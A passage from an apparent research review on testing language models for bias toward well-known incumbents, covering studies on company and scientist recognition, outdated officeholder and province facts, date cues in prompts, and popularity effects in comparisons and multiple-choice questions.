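| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |

For example, if GPT-4o has a 20% chance of giving the right revenue for one company, it has about a 39% chance for a company ten times as large in the same year.

Wrong figures were also more common for larger companies. Correct and wrong answers can both increase because the model declines less often. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives a correct figure for 10% of small companies, a wrong one for 30%, and none for 60%. The factors in the table imply that, for companies ten times as large, it would give a correct figure for about 29%, a wrong one for 42%, and none for 29%. About 41% of the figures it gives would then be right, compared with 25% for the small companies, but more would be wrong in total because it would answer for 71% of companies instead of 40%.

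Familiarity therefore seems to make the model answer more often as well as more accurately. Counting only wrong answers would make the model look worse on incumbents, while counting only correct ones would hide the extra errors. Some of these errors may be mix-ups rather than inventions. For example, a model that has seen forty years of revenue figures for a famous company could give a real figure from the wrong year, and the scoring treats this the same as an invented one.

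Accuracy also varied by year. Llama 3 70B gave the correct revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995, and the models did poorly on years before 1995. Shah and colleagues link the later improvement to the US securities regulator's online database, which has made company filings freely available since 1995. All the models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. The study doesn't explain this drop, which resembles the decline in other models' knowledge of the months before their cutoffs.

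The set of companies changes over time as some go bankrupt and others go public, which could distort both results. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 430 companies with figures for all 43 years. Accuracy changed over time in a similar way, and a tenfold difference in market value still multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 to 2.6.

These results concern size, which isn't the same as age or exposure. A company that went public in 2019 and quickly became huge counts as large here, so the study doesn't show that models know old companies better than young ones of equal value. Exposure is a likely reason for large companies' advantage, because accuracy was also higher for companies with more small investors and more downloads of their filings. But nobody counted the companies' mentions in the training text. A company that first published its accounts in 2021 is at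 a disadvantage, though, because its whole record falls in years that these models know less well.

Shah and colleagues found a similar gap among Spanish soccer clubs. They asked Llama 3 70B how many points each club had earned in past seasons. After they accounted for the season and the club's final position, the odds of a correct answer were about 23 times as high for first-division clubs as for second-division clubs.

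### Scientists and the places they work

Studies of individual scientists examine exposure more closely, and some of their findings bear on institutions. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked models to profile 100,000 physicists and allowed them to reply "Not recognized." Fact-checking showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly profiled 14.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 10.4% and GPT-4o 3.0%.

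Liu and colleagues also report a natural experiment, in which 53 of the physicists got a Wikipedia page between October 2023 and April 2024, the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Compared with similar physicists, their chance of being recognized rose by an estimated 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 37). Liu and colleagues attribute this rise to Wikipedia, but people often get a page because they have just won a prize or made news, and other websites would have written about them at the same time. The result is therefore better evidence that new text in general increases recognition than of how much Wikipedia contributes.

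A burst of coverage may do more for a newcomer than steady attention. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* used page views for 258 news events and found that peak public attention predicted recognition much better than its duration did. A newcomer can also be useful to many people without being recognized. A site that tracked US visa appointments for a peak audience of nearly one million scored only 0.39, lower than software projects with far smaller audiences. People had told each other what the site did without using its name.

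The same study found that an employer's fame can make its staff better known to models. Models recognized computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at the University of California's San Diego and Irvine campuses, even when their work had similar numbers of citations. The study attributes this to there being more English-language text about the leading departments. *Remembering Unequally (2025)* found that models were generally better at listing the coauthors of highly cited researchers, but found no significant difference in clinical medicine.

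### Institutions founded after the cutoff

Mention counts don't help with institutions founded after the training cutoff, because the counts are zero or reflect only advance announcements, whatever the institution's size or quality. The model can answer questions about these institutions correctly only by luck or inference, so it should usually decline. The tester should score them as a separate group, because mixing them with newcomers founded before the cutoff would make the model's knowledge of rarely mentioned institutions look worse than it is.

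Models sometimes decline to answer. *SEAT (2025)* describes a model that was asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on January 16, 2025. The model replied that it could find no information, which was a good answer because its training had ended before Zhelyazkov became prime minister of Bulgaria.

Models can't be relied on to say when they don't know an institution. To a model, an institute founded last month is much like one that doesn't exist, so questions about made-up names show how it is likely to answer questions about a real newcomer. Giordano and Razniewski tried 100 nonexistent entities, including a "Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency." GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43, and Llama 4 Scout for 91. The form of the question matters too. In *PhantomBench (2026)*, models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a nonexistent concept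 meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. A tester could use both forms, since someone reading about a new institute will probably assume it exists and ask what it does.

A newcomer's name can make it even harder to tell whether a model knows it. *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers about 2,100 entities that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, a quarter of them businesses or other organizations. One is Raytheon Technologies, which was formed by a merger in 2020 and whose name includes that of a much older company. A model trained before the merger could answer fluently about the new company using facts about the old one.

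Onoe and colleagues hid a few words in sentences about each entity and measured how well models predicted the hidden words. The models did worse on entities from 2020 and 2021, most of which were too new to appear in the models' training text. Putting a one-sentence definition of the entity before the test sentence helped most with these newer entities, reducing GPT-Neo's perplexity by 33% for the newest ones, compared with 19% for popular ones. Retrieval can supply such a definition.

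### How ignorance can look like favoritism

A model without search can't list a candidate it has never seen. For a newcomer to appear in an answer about the leading institutes in a field, the model must both know it and choose it:

P(listed) = P(known) × P(listed | known).

Suppose a field has six old institutes and four new ones, all equally good. The model knows the six old ones and one new one, and it lists three of those seven at random. Each of the seven, including the new one, appears in 3/7, or 43%, of its answers. The four new institutes appear in 11% on average, because three of them never appear. The model therefore lists old institutes four times as often as new ones on average, although it has no preference between old and new.

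Sharma's study of startups shows how hard it is to interpret a low listing rate without this breakdown. Sharma asked about each startup by name and also asked seven open questions, such as which tools of the startup's type launched in 2025 were best. GPT-4o-mini named the startup in only 26 of 784 answers to the open questions, or 3.3%. Sharma suggests that one cause is the dominance of established companies in the training text. But the startups came from a 2025 list of new products and the model had no access to search, so most of them may not have appeared in its training text at all. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, named the startup in 8.3% of answers.

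Short lists also keep these rates low. If fifty products deserve a place and each answer names five, an impartial model that knew all fifty would name each one 10% of the time. *Measuring GEO Visibility (2026)* adds that the open questions asked for new products while the direct ones supplied the name, so the two rates come from different tasks. The large gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much the model favors incumbents.

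A model with no preference against an institute may know about it and still leave it out of a list because it can't recall the name. Listing an institute requires going from a description to a name, while answering a question about a named institute requires the reverse. A model might know who founded an institute but fail to name the institute when given the founder. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions, although they were just as good at picking the right answer from several choices. The tester should therefore ask about both institutions in both directions. If the model does about equally well on both institutions and still leaves the newcomer out of its lists, lack of knowledge is not a good explanation.

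## Testing whether the model uses the newer fact it knows

A model can pass every knowledge test about a successor and still name the predecessor when someone asks an ordinary question. To check for this, the tester asks the same question twice, once plainly ("Who is the director of the institute?") and once with a date cue ("As of November 2026, who is the director of the institute?"). If the model names the successor only when given the date, it has the newer fact but didn't use it to answer the plain question. If it names the predecessor both times, it may lack the newer fact, or the cue may have been too weak. Some answers will change merely because the wording did, so the tester should also count cases where the date cue turns a right answer into a wrong one.

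### Officeholders in four base models

Hossain and colleagues ran a large version of this test. From Wikidata they took 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They kept a change only if the predecessor had served at least 180 days and the successor took over within about 60 days. They tested base models, which have only been pretrained and often don't answer questions the way a chatbot would. They therefore compared the average log-probability per token that each model gave to the predecessor's and successor's names, instead of reading the models' replies.

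A record counts as a conflict if the model ranks the older name ahead on the plain question but the newer name ahead when the question includes the cue, which is "As of" followed by a date from the successor's term. The filter for facts the model never learned removes records in which the newer name's average probability per token is below about 5% even with the cue. The last two columns of the table show the share of conflicts in which a different addition to the plain question put the newer name ahead.

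| Model | Older name ahead, all records | Records kept by the filter | Conflicts among kept records | Fixed by "In [date]:" | Fixed by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Even a model with no information about either person would put the older name ahead about half the time, so the first column alone does not show a lean toward incumbents. The conflict rate is more informative, and it is much lower.

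Even some of the conflicts may be near ties that a small change in wording reversed. Before filtering, Llama put the newer name ahead in 46.0% of records after the plain question and 50.5% after the dated one. Since 7.3% of records switched from the older name to the newer, about 2.8% must have switched the other way. For the smallest Qwen model, the same calculation gives 2.4% switching to the newer name and 1.9% switching away from it. The date cue clearly helped Llama on balance, but its effect on the smallest Qwen model is hard to distinguish from noise.

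Because a conflict is defined as a case that "As of" fixes, Hossain and colleagues tested the remedy with a second wording, "In" and a date before the question. This wording failed in 19–39% of the cases where "As of" had worked, so a tester who tries only one wording will miss some newer facts that the model knows but doesn't use. Asking the model for the most up-to-date fact worked much less well than giving it a date. On records without a conflict, adding the date left the models' choices unchanged 93–98% of the time.

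These gains were in which name the models rated higher, and they did not carry over to the answers the models wrote. When Hossain and colleagues let the models answer freely, the models gave the newer name in only 1–15% of conflicts with the date prefix and in 0–21% with the plain question. Many answers were definitions, such as that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. A user of these base models would therefore see little benefit from adding the date.

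Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 7–24% of records before filtering, though there were only 183 such records. The affected facts also varied by model. Of the 1,287 records where at least one model had a conflict, only six had conflicts in all four models. A list of affected institutions made with one model is therefore a poor guide to which institutions are affected in another.

### What activation patching adds

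Hossain and colleagues also looked for the point inside the models where the date changes the answer. These models process a prompt through 28 or 32 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In activation patching, the researcher runs the dated question and saves the last token's hidden state after one layer. The researcher then runs the plain question, replaces the hidden state at the same point with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer switches to the successor, the saved hidden state contained enough information to switch it.

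Copying from the most effective layer switched the answer in 72–85% of conflicts, while copying from the first 60% or so of the layers did almost nothing. This suggests that the date takes effect late in the processing, but the evidence is limited. A late hidden state of the last token nearly determines the next word, so copying it is close to copying the answer itself. In Llama, the most effective layer was the last one.

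A second experiment avoids this problem. Hossain and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states for the dated and plain versions of a question over many conflicts, then added this average to the hidden state for the plain question. This switched the answer in 62% of conflicts in the larger Qwen model, compared with 18% for a random change of the same size. In Mistral the figures were 29% and 24%, so the direction of the change mattered little there.

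Neither experiment explains why the older name leads, and Hossain and colleagues tested the frequency explanation only indirectly. To test it directly, one could take a model whose training text is public, count the documents that name each officeholder together with the office, and check whether conflicts become more common as the predecessor's lead in mentions grows. One could also follow a single model through its intermediate versions, a test Hossain and colleagues leave to later work.

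### A reform that changed thousands of facts at once

The study of Vietnam's 2025 reform found a much stronger default to the old answer in the replies of deployed models. Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province alone for at least half of a set of old communes and wards when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganization. Of the 20 models that passed, 14 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of these places when the question didn't mention the reorganization. The other six did so for 24–55%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 51%. Muse-Glimmer-30B, whose standard prompt template includes the current date, scored highest at 55%.

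A strict score like this doesn't distinguish answers that mention both provinces from those that give only the old one. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one. Mentioning the new province tells readers about a change they would otherwise have no reason to suspect. The share of answers with only the old province ranged from 14% to 100% across the 14 models, so a tester should report that share alongside the strict score.

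To test whether the models were just repeating the old province's name from the question, Phan and Nguyen removed the name and identified each place by its ward and district. Nineteen of the 20 models still gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave only the old one in 98% of its answers. The models must have recalled the old province from their weights.

A stronger objection is that the reform abolished districts, so a question that names one could reasonably be about the past. When Phan and Nguyen used the ward's new name and no district, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85–93% of cases where the name had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek still gave the old province in 82%. The wording of the question therefore explains much of the two Claude models' behavior but little of DeepSeek's. Questions about institutions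 have the same problem, since one that uses a ministry's former name could reasonably be about the period when it had that name.

### Choosing a fair cue

Phan and Nguyen compared two cues, a bare date and a mention of the reform. Mentioning the reform hints that the old province may be wrong. With this cue, MiniMax-M3, which didn't pass the knowledge test, rose from 0% to 43% correct, probably by guessing a plausible neighboring province. With the date alone, it and two similar models stayed at 1–8%. Similarly, a tester who asks who runs a company "after the recent change of leadership" can't tell whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

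The date cue is fairer, but it misses some newer facts that a model knows. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province for 20% of places when the question included the date, and for 78% when it mentioned the reform.

The test also needs cases where the right answer stayed the same, because otherwise a model that changes its answer whenever it sees a date would look well informed. Phan and Nguyen used places whose province had kept its name, either because the reform left it alone or because it absorbed its neighbors. Neither cue made much difference on these places for most of the leading models. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, however, became 18–21 points less accurate with either cue and assigned places to neighboring provinces that had not absorbed them. A test of institutions could use directors who are still in office for the same purpose.

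### Where to put the date

Many developers put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen found that this often isn't enough to make a model use the newer fact. They asked about places without naming the province and counted the answers that gave only the old province.

| Date given | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
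| None | 78–100% for every model | 78–100% for every model |
| "Today is" and a date, in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of" and a date, in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

The position of the date seems to matter more than its phrasing. Moving the same "Today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question lowered the share of old answers for six of eight models. An "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a model may treat a date in the system prompt as background about the present, and a date in the question as part of what the user wants to know.

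Giving the models a tool that supplies the date didn't solve the problem either. Of six models tested without reasoning, five never used the tool. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province each time. Even when Phan and Nguyen put the tool's result in the conversation, 69–99% of answers contained only the old province.

Muse-Glimmer was the exception: the date in its own template made a large difference. Removing the block that states its cutoff and the current date lowered the share of answers giving only the new province from 55% to 9%. Operators often don't see such templates, so the same model can appear up to date on one service and out of date on another.

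Reasoning helps a model apply a date it has, but doesn't reliably make it take the date into account unprompted. Turning reasoning on raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score from 20% to 94% when the prompt included a date cue. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 51% to 9% on a plain question, largely because the model started naming both provinces, with the old one first.

Phan and Nguyen designed the date-placement comparisons after seeing their first results, and most figures come from single runs. When they repeated some of the tests, overall rates changed by up to 10 points, and adding a neutral system prompt changed individual results by up to 45 points. The large drops when the question includes a date are convincing, but the small differences between models are not.

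### Old and new documents together

Models that knew about the reform also used conflicting documents better. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the reform and one from after it, both from Wikipedia or both generated from the official tables. When given both passages, seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers to 14–30% of the questions, compared with 2–19% when given only the newer one. Labeling each passage with its date recovered at most 4 points.

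In a harder setup, the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one was a short generated text that stated its fact directly. The small models gave outdated answers to 32–62% of questions in this setup. Five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers to 0–5% of questions in the first setup and 1–16% in the second. Those five were also larger or came from other providers, so their lower rates may reflect general ability rather than knowledge of the reform.

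### Why the two studies differ so much

Hossain and colleagues found conflicts in at most about a tenth of the records they kept, while most of the informed models in the Vietnamese study defaulted to the old map. Part of the gap comes from the studies' different denominators. Hossain and colleagues kept records in which the older officeholder's name remained ahead even with the date cue. Among records where the cue put the newer name ahead, the older name still led on the plain question in about 5% for the smallest Qwen model and 14% for Llama. Lucky guesses probably lower these figures, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

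The kind of change is a more likely explanation. When a company replaces its chief executive, news articles name the new person and the office together. Few articles say which province a particular commune now belongs to, so a model may have to work this out from the merger of the provinces. GPT-6 named the right successor every time when asked plainly about the 29 provinces that had been merged into ones with different names. But it gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time when the plain question was about an individual place inside one of them. A model could similarly know that two universities have merged and still place a department in the one that no longer exists.

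The changes also differed in how recent they were. Suppose 10 documents a month mention a commune and its province. Then 2,400 documents give the old province in the 20 years before the reform, and 60 give the new one in the six months after it, a ratio of 40 to 1. For a head of government who served four years and whose successor had served three by the model's cutoff, equal monthly coverage gives a ratio of only 4 to 3. Many of the officeholder changes were several years old by the time the models were trained, while the reform was recent for every model that knew it. This difference would fit the frequency explanation, but Phan and Nguyen didn't measure training text either.

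The two studies also tested different kinds of models. Developers train deployed models further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and Hossain and colleagues excluded such models because that training could obscure what the weights contain. Neither study shows whether this training makes models favor the older answer more or less. Putting the officeholder questions to the deployed models and scoring their written replies would separate the effect of the kind of model from the effect of the kind of change.

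Until someone does this, testers should expect results to vary by event. A new director at an otherwise unchanged institute resembles the officeholder cases, while a merger, renaming or reorganization resembles the Vietnamese case. After one of these larger changes, a model may have outdated information about every part of the institution even though it can correctly state that the change happened.

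### Multiple choice as a second check

A tester can also check whether a model knows the newer fact by offering the old and new answers as options. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) introduced evolveQA, a set of 922 questions built from time-stamped documents from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. They chose these sources because tests based on Wikidata tend to cover popular entities that models memorize easily. Accuracy was 6–31% lower on facts that had changed, according to the summary in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026). Models often gave the outdated answer when writing freely but picked the current one from a list.

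This pattern looks like a model failing to use a newer fact it knows, and it is especially relevant here because it comes from organizations' own documents. But recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, and a model can also choose correctly by ruling out options it finds implausible. A correct choice is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to a question that specifies a date.

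Phan and Nguyen note in their review of earlier work that hints giving a date before the model's cutoff changed accuracy little in evolveQA. They also report mostly small gains from a date prefix in WikiRecentChanges, a set of about 2,400 changed and 2,400 stable facts. The set comes from *When Facts Change*, a 2026 paper by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar with the same main title as Phan and Nguyen's. We can learn little from the second result about unused knowledge, because Wallat and colleagues study facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and a date can't bring out a fact the model never learned.

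### Checking the answer key

All these tests depend on knowing the right answer for each date, and an outdated answer key can favor incumbents. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular sets of test questions with current information from the web. Of the answers that can change over time, 24–64% were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17–24% of such questions. These shares are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was right in about 90% of the cases checked.

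Wikidata has the same weakness. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited questions about obscure entities and found that about 75% of those on company headquarters had stale answers. For example, Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by using only changes with recorded dates for both the old and new facts, but they had not yet finished checking a sample by hand. A tester with a few dozen institutions can avoid the problem by checking each answer against the institution's own website.

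### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

A wrong name in an answer may belong to a former officeholder or to someone who never held the post. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separate these errors in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* by comparing each answer with the full list of past holders. Their data contain 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who leads a government, chairs an organization, coaches a team or owns a company. They tested six chat models with up to 9 billion parameters.

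Three of Llama 2's errors show why the distinction matters. For these questions its cutoff was September 2022.

- Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was in office at the cutoff. The model was simply out of date and needed a newer source.
- Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it named Toshiba instead of Sharp. The change of owner came before the cutoff, so the newer fact may have been in the training text.
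- Asked who coached the Croatian soccer club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named Slaven Bilić, who isn't on the list of the club's coaches. This answer appears to be invented.

Only the Dynabook error might be a case where the model knew the newer fact but didn't use it, and even there the question already contained a year. The model may never have learned of the sale, so the tester would still have to try other wordings. Answers classed as invented also need checking because, as Elbadry and colleagues point out, an answer can fail to match when the list of holders is incomplete or uses a different spelling.

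A test for incumbency bias should count invented answers separately, because a model that makes up a director for a little-known institute is unreliable but isn't favoring the previous director.

### Detecting outdated facts from inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues then tested whether they could detect from the model's hidden states that a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the start of each answer and tested it on facts left out of its training data. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

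The classifier scored 0.80–0.93 across the six models. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of factual error averaged only 0.49–0.56, because a model can be as sure of a former officeholder as of a current one. Asking for a confidence score, or repeating the question to see whether the answer varies, is therefore a poor way to find outdated answers.

A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training, so the detector presumably picks up signs that a change was likely. Elbadry and colleagues tested the simplest sign, how often the post had changed hands before the cutoff. They used that rate to estimate the chance of a change since the cutoff, as in the earlier example of an office that changes hands every five years. On the facts with at least one earlier change, this estimate alone scored 0.71 and the detector scored 0.91. The hidden states therefore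 seem to contain more information than the post's rate of turnover, although the experiment doesn't show what that information is.

The detector could help decide which answers to look up. In a simulation where the system could check 20% of the questions, ranking them by the detector's score found 63% of the outdated answers. Ranking by past turnover found 49%, ranking by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer found 45%, and checking at random would find about 20%. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer, but real searches don't always do so.

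The detector is less accurate for facts that rarely appear with a date. Elbadry and colleagues counted each fact's dated mentions in Dolma. AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Facts about a young institute with little coverage would probably fall in the lowest quarter or have even fewer dated mentions.

Hossain and colleagues had tried a similar classifier, but it failed, scoring 0.47–0.66 and catching only 3–23% of the conflicts at their main setting. The two results are compatible because the detectors had different targets. Elbadry's targets facts that changed after the cutoff, which the model can't have learned and has to look up. Hossain's targeted facts where the model had learned the newer answer but still ranked the older one higher. Such conflicts made up only 2–7% of the test questions, and the smallest model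 yielded only 123 training examples.

No tested method can therefore identify in advance which newer facts a model knows but doesn't use. The practical alternative is to put a date in every question whose answer can change, and to check with questions about unchanged institutions that the date doesn't make the answers worse. A date doesn't help with facts that changed after the training cutoff, because the model never learned the newer ones, so those answers have to come from a search.

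## Testing comparisons and recommendations with merit held equal

A model that has current facts about two institutions may still favor the better-known one. Ordinary recommendations can't show whether it does, because famous institutions are often also better. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' judgments of popularity follow exposure, but the question here is about judgments of merit. To answer it, a tester has to vary fame while holding merit equal, or measure both and separate their effects.

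### The controlled test

For recommendations, the tester can repeat the earlier test of two equal suppliers with many other pairs of names, swapping both the names and their order for each pair. A hundred different pairs are more informative than a hundred repeats of one pair, because anything peculiar to those two names affects every repeat.

When a comparison is on a measurable quantity, the tester can use candidates of unequal merit, because the regression introduced earlier has separate coefficients for exposure (*w*ₙ), merit (*w*ᵥ) and position (*b*). Suppose the fitted *w*ₙ is 0.4 (using natural logarithms), and the training text mentions an incumbent 20 times as often as an equally good newcomer. The difference in exposure adds 0.4 × ln 20, or about 1.2, to the log-odds of choosing the incumbent. If the odds would otherwise be even, they become *e*^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1, and the model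 chooses the incumbent about 77% of the time.

The same figures show how much better the newcomer must be to make up for its obscurity. If *w*ᵥ is 1.5, the model is equally likely to choose either one when the newcomer's true value is *e*^(1.2/1.5), or about 2.2, times the incumbent's. This break-even point is usually easier to interpret than the coefficient.

The order of the names also affects the model's choice. If *b* is 0.5, the model picks the incumbent 85% of the time when its name comes first and 67% when it comes second. A tester who used only one order would mismeasure how strongly the model favors the incumbent.

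The regression works poorly if fame and merit rise together in the test pairs, as how often a country is mentioned rises with its land area. So the test needs many pairs in which the less famous candidate has the higher value on the measure of merit.

Asking the model for each value separately also helps distinguish outdated knowledge from a preference for fame. If a young university has doubled its enrollment since most of the training text was written, the model's figure may be too low, and a regression on the true figures could make that error look like such a preference.

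### How small models learn to choose by frequency

Chan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that uneven mentions cause such a lean, because they changed the training text and measured the effect. They trained models with 163 million parameters on two passes through about a billion tokens, and every 200 steps had them compare pairs of countries in both orders. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in sentences that stated correct comparisons. At each checkpoint they fitted a regression like the one above, then removed one term at a time. The more a removal worsened the predictions, the more the model's choices depended on that term.

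When the added sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases. They first chose the country they had seen more often, a tendency that peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. They then chose by position in the prompt. From about step 2,500, they increasingly chose the country that was actually larger. With 0.01% or less, they kept choosing by position, and with 1% they skipped the position phase. The amount of added text did not affect the early frequency phase.

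In the natural mixture, the most-mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned one. When Chan and colleagues selected other text in which the ratio was only 11, the frequency phase nearly disappeared, and correct comparison emerged sooner and more strongly. However, selecting text this way also changes its topics, for example by leaving out documents about US politics, so the number of mentions was not the only difference.

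In the natural mixture, the accuracy gap in favor of more-mentioned countries, described earlier, shrank but was still there late in training.

The three phases tend to appear in the same order in the OLMo-2 models, which learn from natural text without added comparisons. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32B model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. When comparing countries by area, the 1B and 7B models never progressed beyond choosing by position. The 13B model began to choose correctly after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. Nobody changed the training text of these larger models, so the cause of their similar pattern can't be determined from these results.

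Three of the nine comparisons concern US universities. For some tasks, Chan and colleagues report how the 32B model's choices changed when they reversed the order of the names.

| Comparison | Training tokens so far | Choice followed position | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country area | 5 trillion | 12.8% | 78.1% | 9.1% |
| University enrollment | 5 trillion | 37.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
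| University founding year | 1 trillion | 35.0% | 34.6% | 30.4% |

If the model strongly preferred a famous university that was the smaller of the two, it would answer wrongly in both orders. It was wrong in both orders in only 9.3% of enrollment pairs, and some of these errors could come from incorrect enrollment figures the model had learned. The answer depended on the order of the names in four times as many pairs. Comparing universities in only one order with this model would therefore mostly measure the effect of that order.

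### Finished models that have the right figures

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with up to 32 billion parameters on ten quantities, including river length, stadium capacity and the enrollment of 1,000 universities. To account for missing knowledge, they asked each model to compare two entities and, in separate prompts, to give the figure for each. The models would have made fewer mistakes in the comparisons if they had followed their own figures.

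To isolate the effect of popularity, Lehmann and colleagues sorted the comparisons by four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the larger entity also the more popular one?
- Does it come first in the prompt?
- Is its name more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "largest"?
- Do the model's own figures put the two in the right order?

These questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and the researchers drew the same number of comparisons from each. In the resulting set, popular entities were no more likely than less popular ones to be larger, and the models were no more likely to have the right figures for them.

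Accuracy was still about 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when the larger entity was the more popular one. A model that gets 60% right when the larger entity is less popular would get 66–75% right when it is more popular. Order had a bigger effect in every model, and nearly doubled the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy when it favored the right answer. In the largest models, having the right figures multiplied accuracy by about 1.5. Those models also followed their figures more often when the figures were reliable.

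This is better evidence of a preference than Chan's late accuracy gap, because it accounts for each model's knowledge. But it doesn't measure the effect on newcomers. Lehmann and colleagues chose the most popular entities of each type, so even the lesser-known universities in their sample are fairly well known. They also measured popularity by page views rather than mentions in the training text.

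Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5–9 points but didn't remove the inconsistency. This was partly because, in many of the reasoning texts, the answer seemed to come first, followed by figures chosen to support it. It is safer to ask for each figure in a separate prompt and compare the two outside the model.

### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice questions

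Abdallah and colleagues tested a related problem with PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 quiz questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. They had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers per question, measured the popularity of each by Wikipedia page views, and built several versions of the question. The wrong answers are chosen at random in one version, all more popular than the right answer in another, and all less popular in a third.

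Their main result comes from the version in which every wrong answer is more popular. They calculated the rank correlation between whether a model was right and how popular its chosen answer was. For Llama-3-8B the correlation was −0.87, and they take such values as evidence of a strong bias.

Most of that correlation is built into the test. If every wrong answer is more popular than the right one, then every mistake, whatever its cause, is a choice of something more popular. Suppose this also holds across questions, so that every wrong option in the set is more popular than every right one. For a model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, the correlation is then

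−√(3*p*(1 − *p*)),

or slightly stronger if some options tie in popularity. A program that picks at random has *p* = 0.25 and scores −0.75. Llama-3-8B answered 45.5% correctly, for which the formula gives −0.86, almost exactly the reported figure. The correlation therefore adds almost nothing to what the accuracy already shows.

Comparing accuracy between the versions is a better test. The first row of the table averages results from 22 open models over four sources of questions. The other rows cover 874 questions that each require several steps of reasoning.

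| Model | Random wrong answers | All more popular | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 open models | 42.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The open models did no worse on average when all the wrong answers were famous, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 9 points lower than when the wrong answers were obscure. That difference is too large to be chance.

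Neither result is conclusive, because the wrong answers differ in more than popularity. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names can be easy to rule out when they have little to do with the question, which could hide a pull toward fame in the open models. But GPT-4o rated the popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible on average, which could explain part of Claude's drop. The version with less popular wrong answers is also diluted, because the researchers used the random selection when a right answer was too obscure to have three less popular alternatives.

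Abdallah and colleagues give two further reasons to think that the errors aren't just ignorance. They asked five open models the questions without any options, then looked only at those each model had answered correctly. When given these questions again with popular wrong answers among the options, the models got only 52% right. The researchers don't report how the models did on the same questions with random or obscure wrong answers, so the drop could come from the multiple-choice format rather than the famous names.

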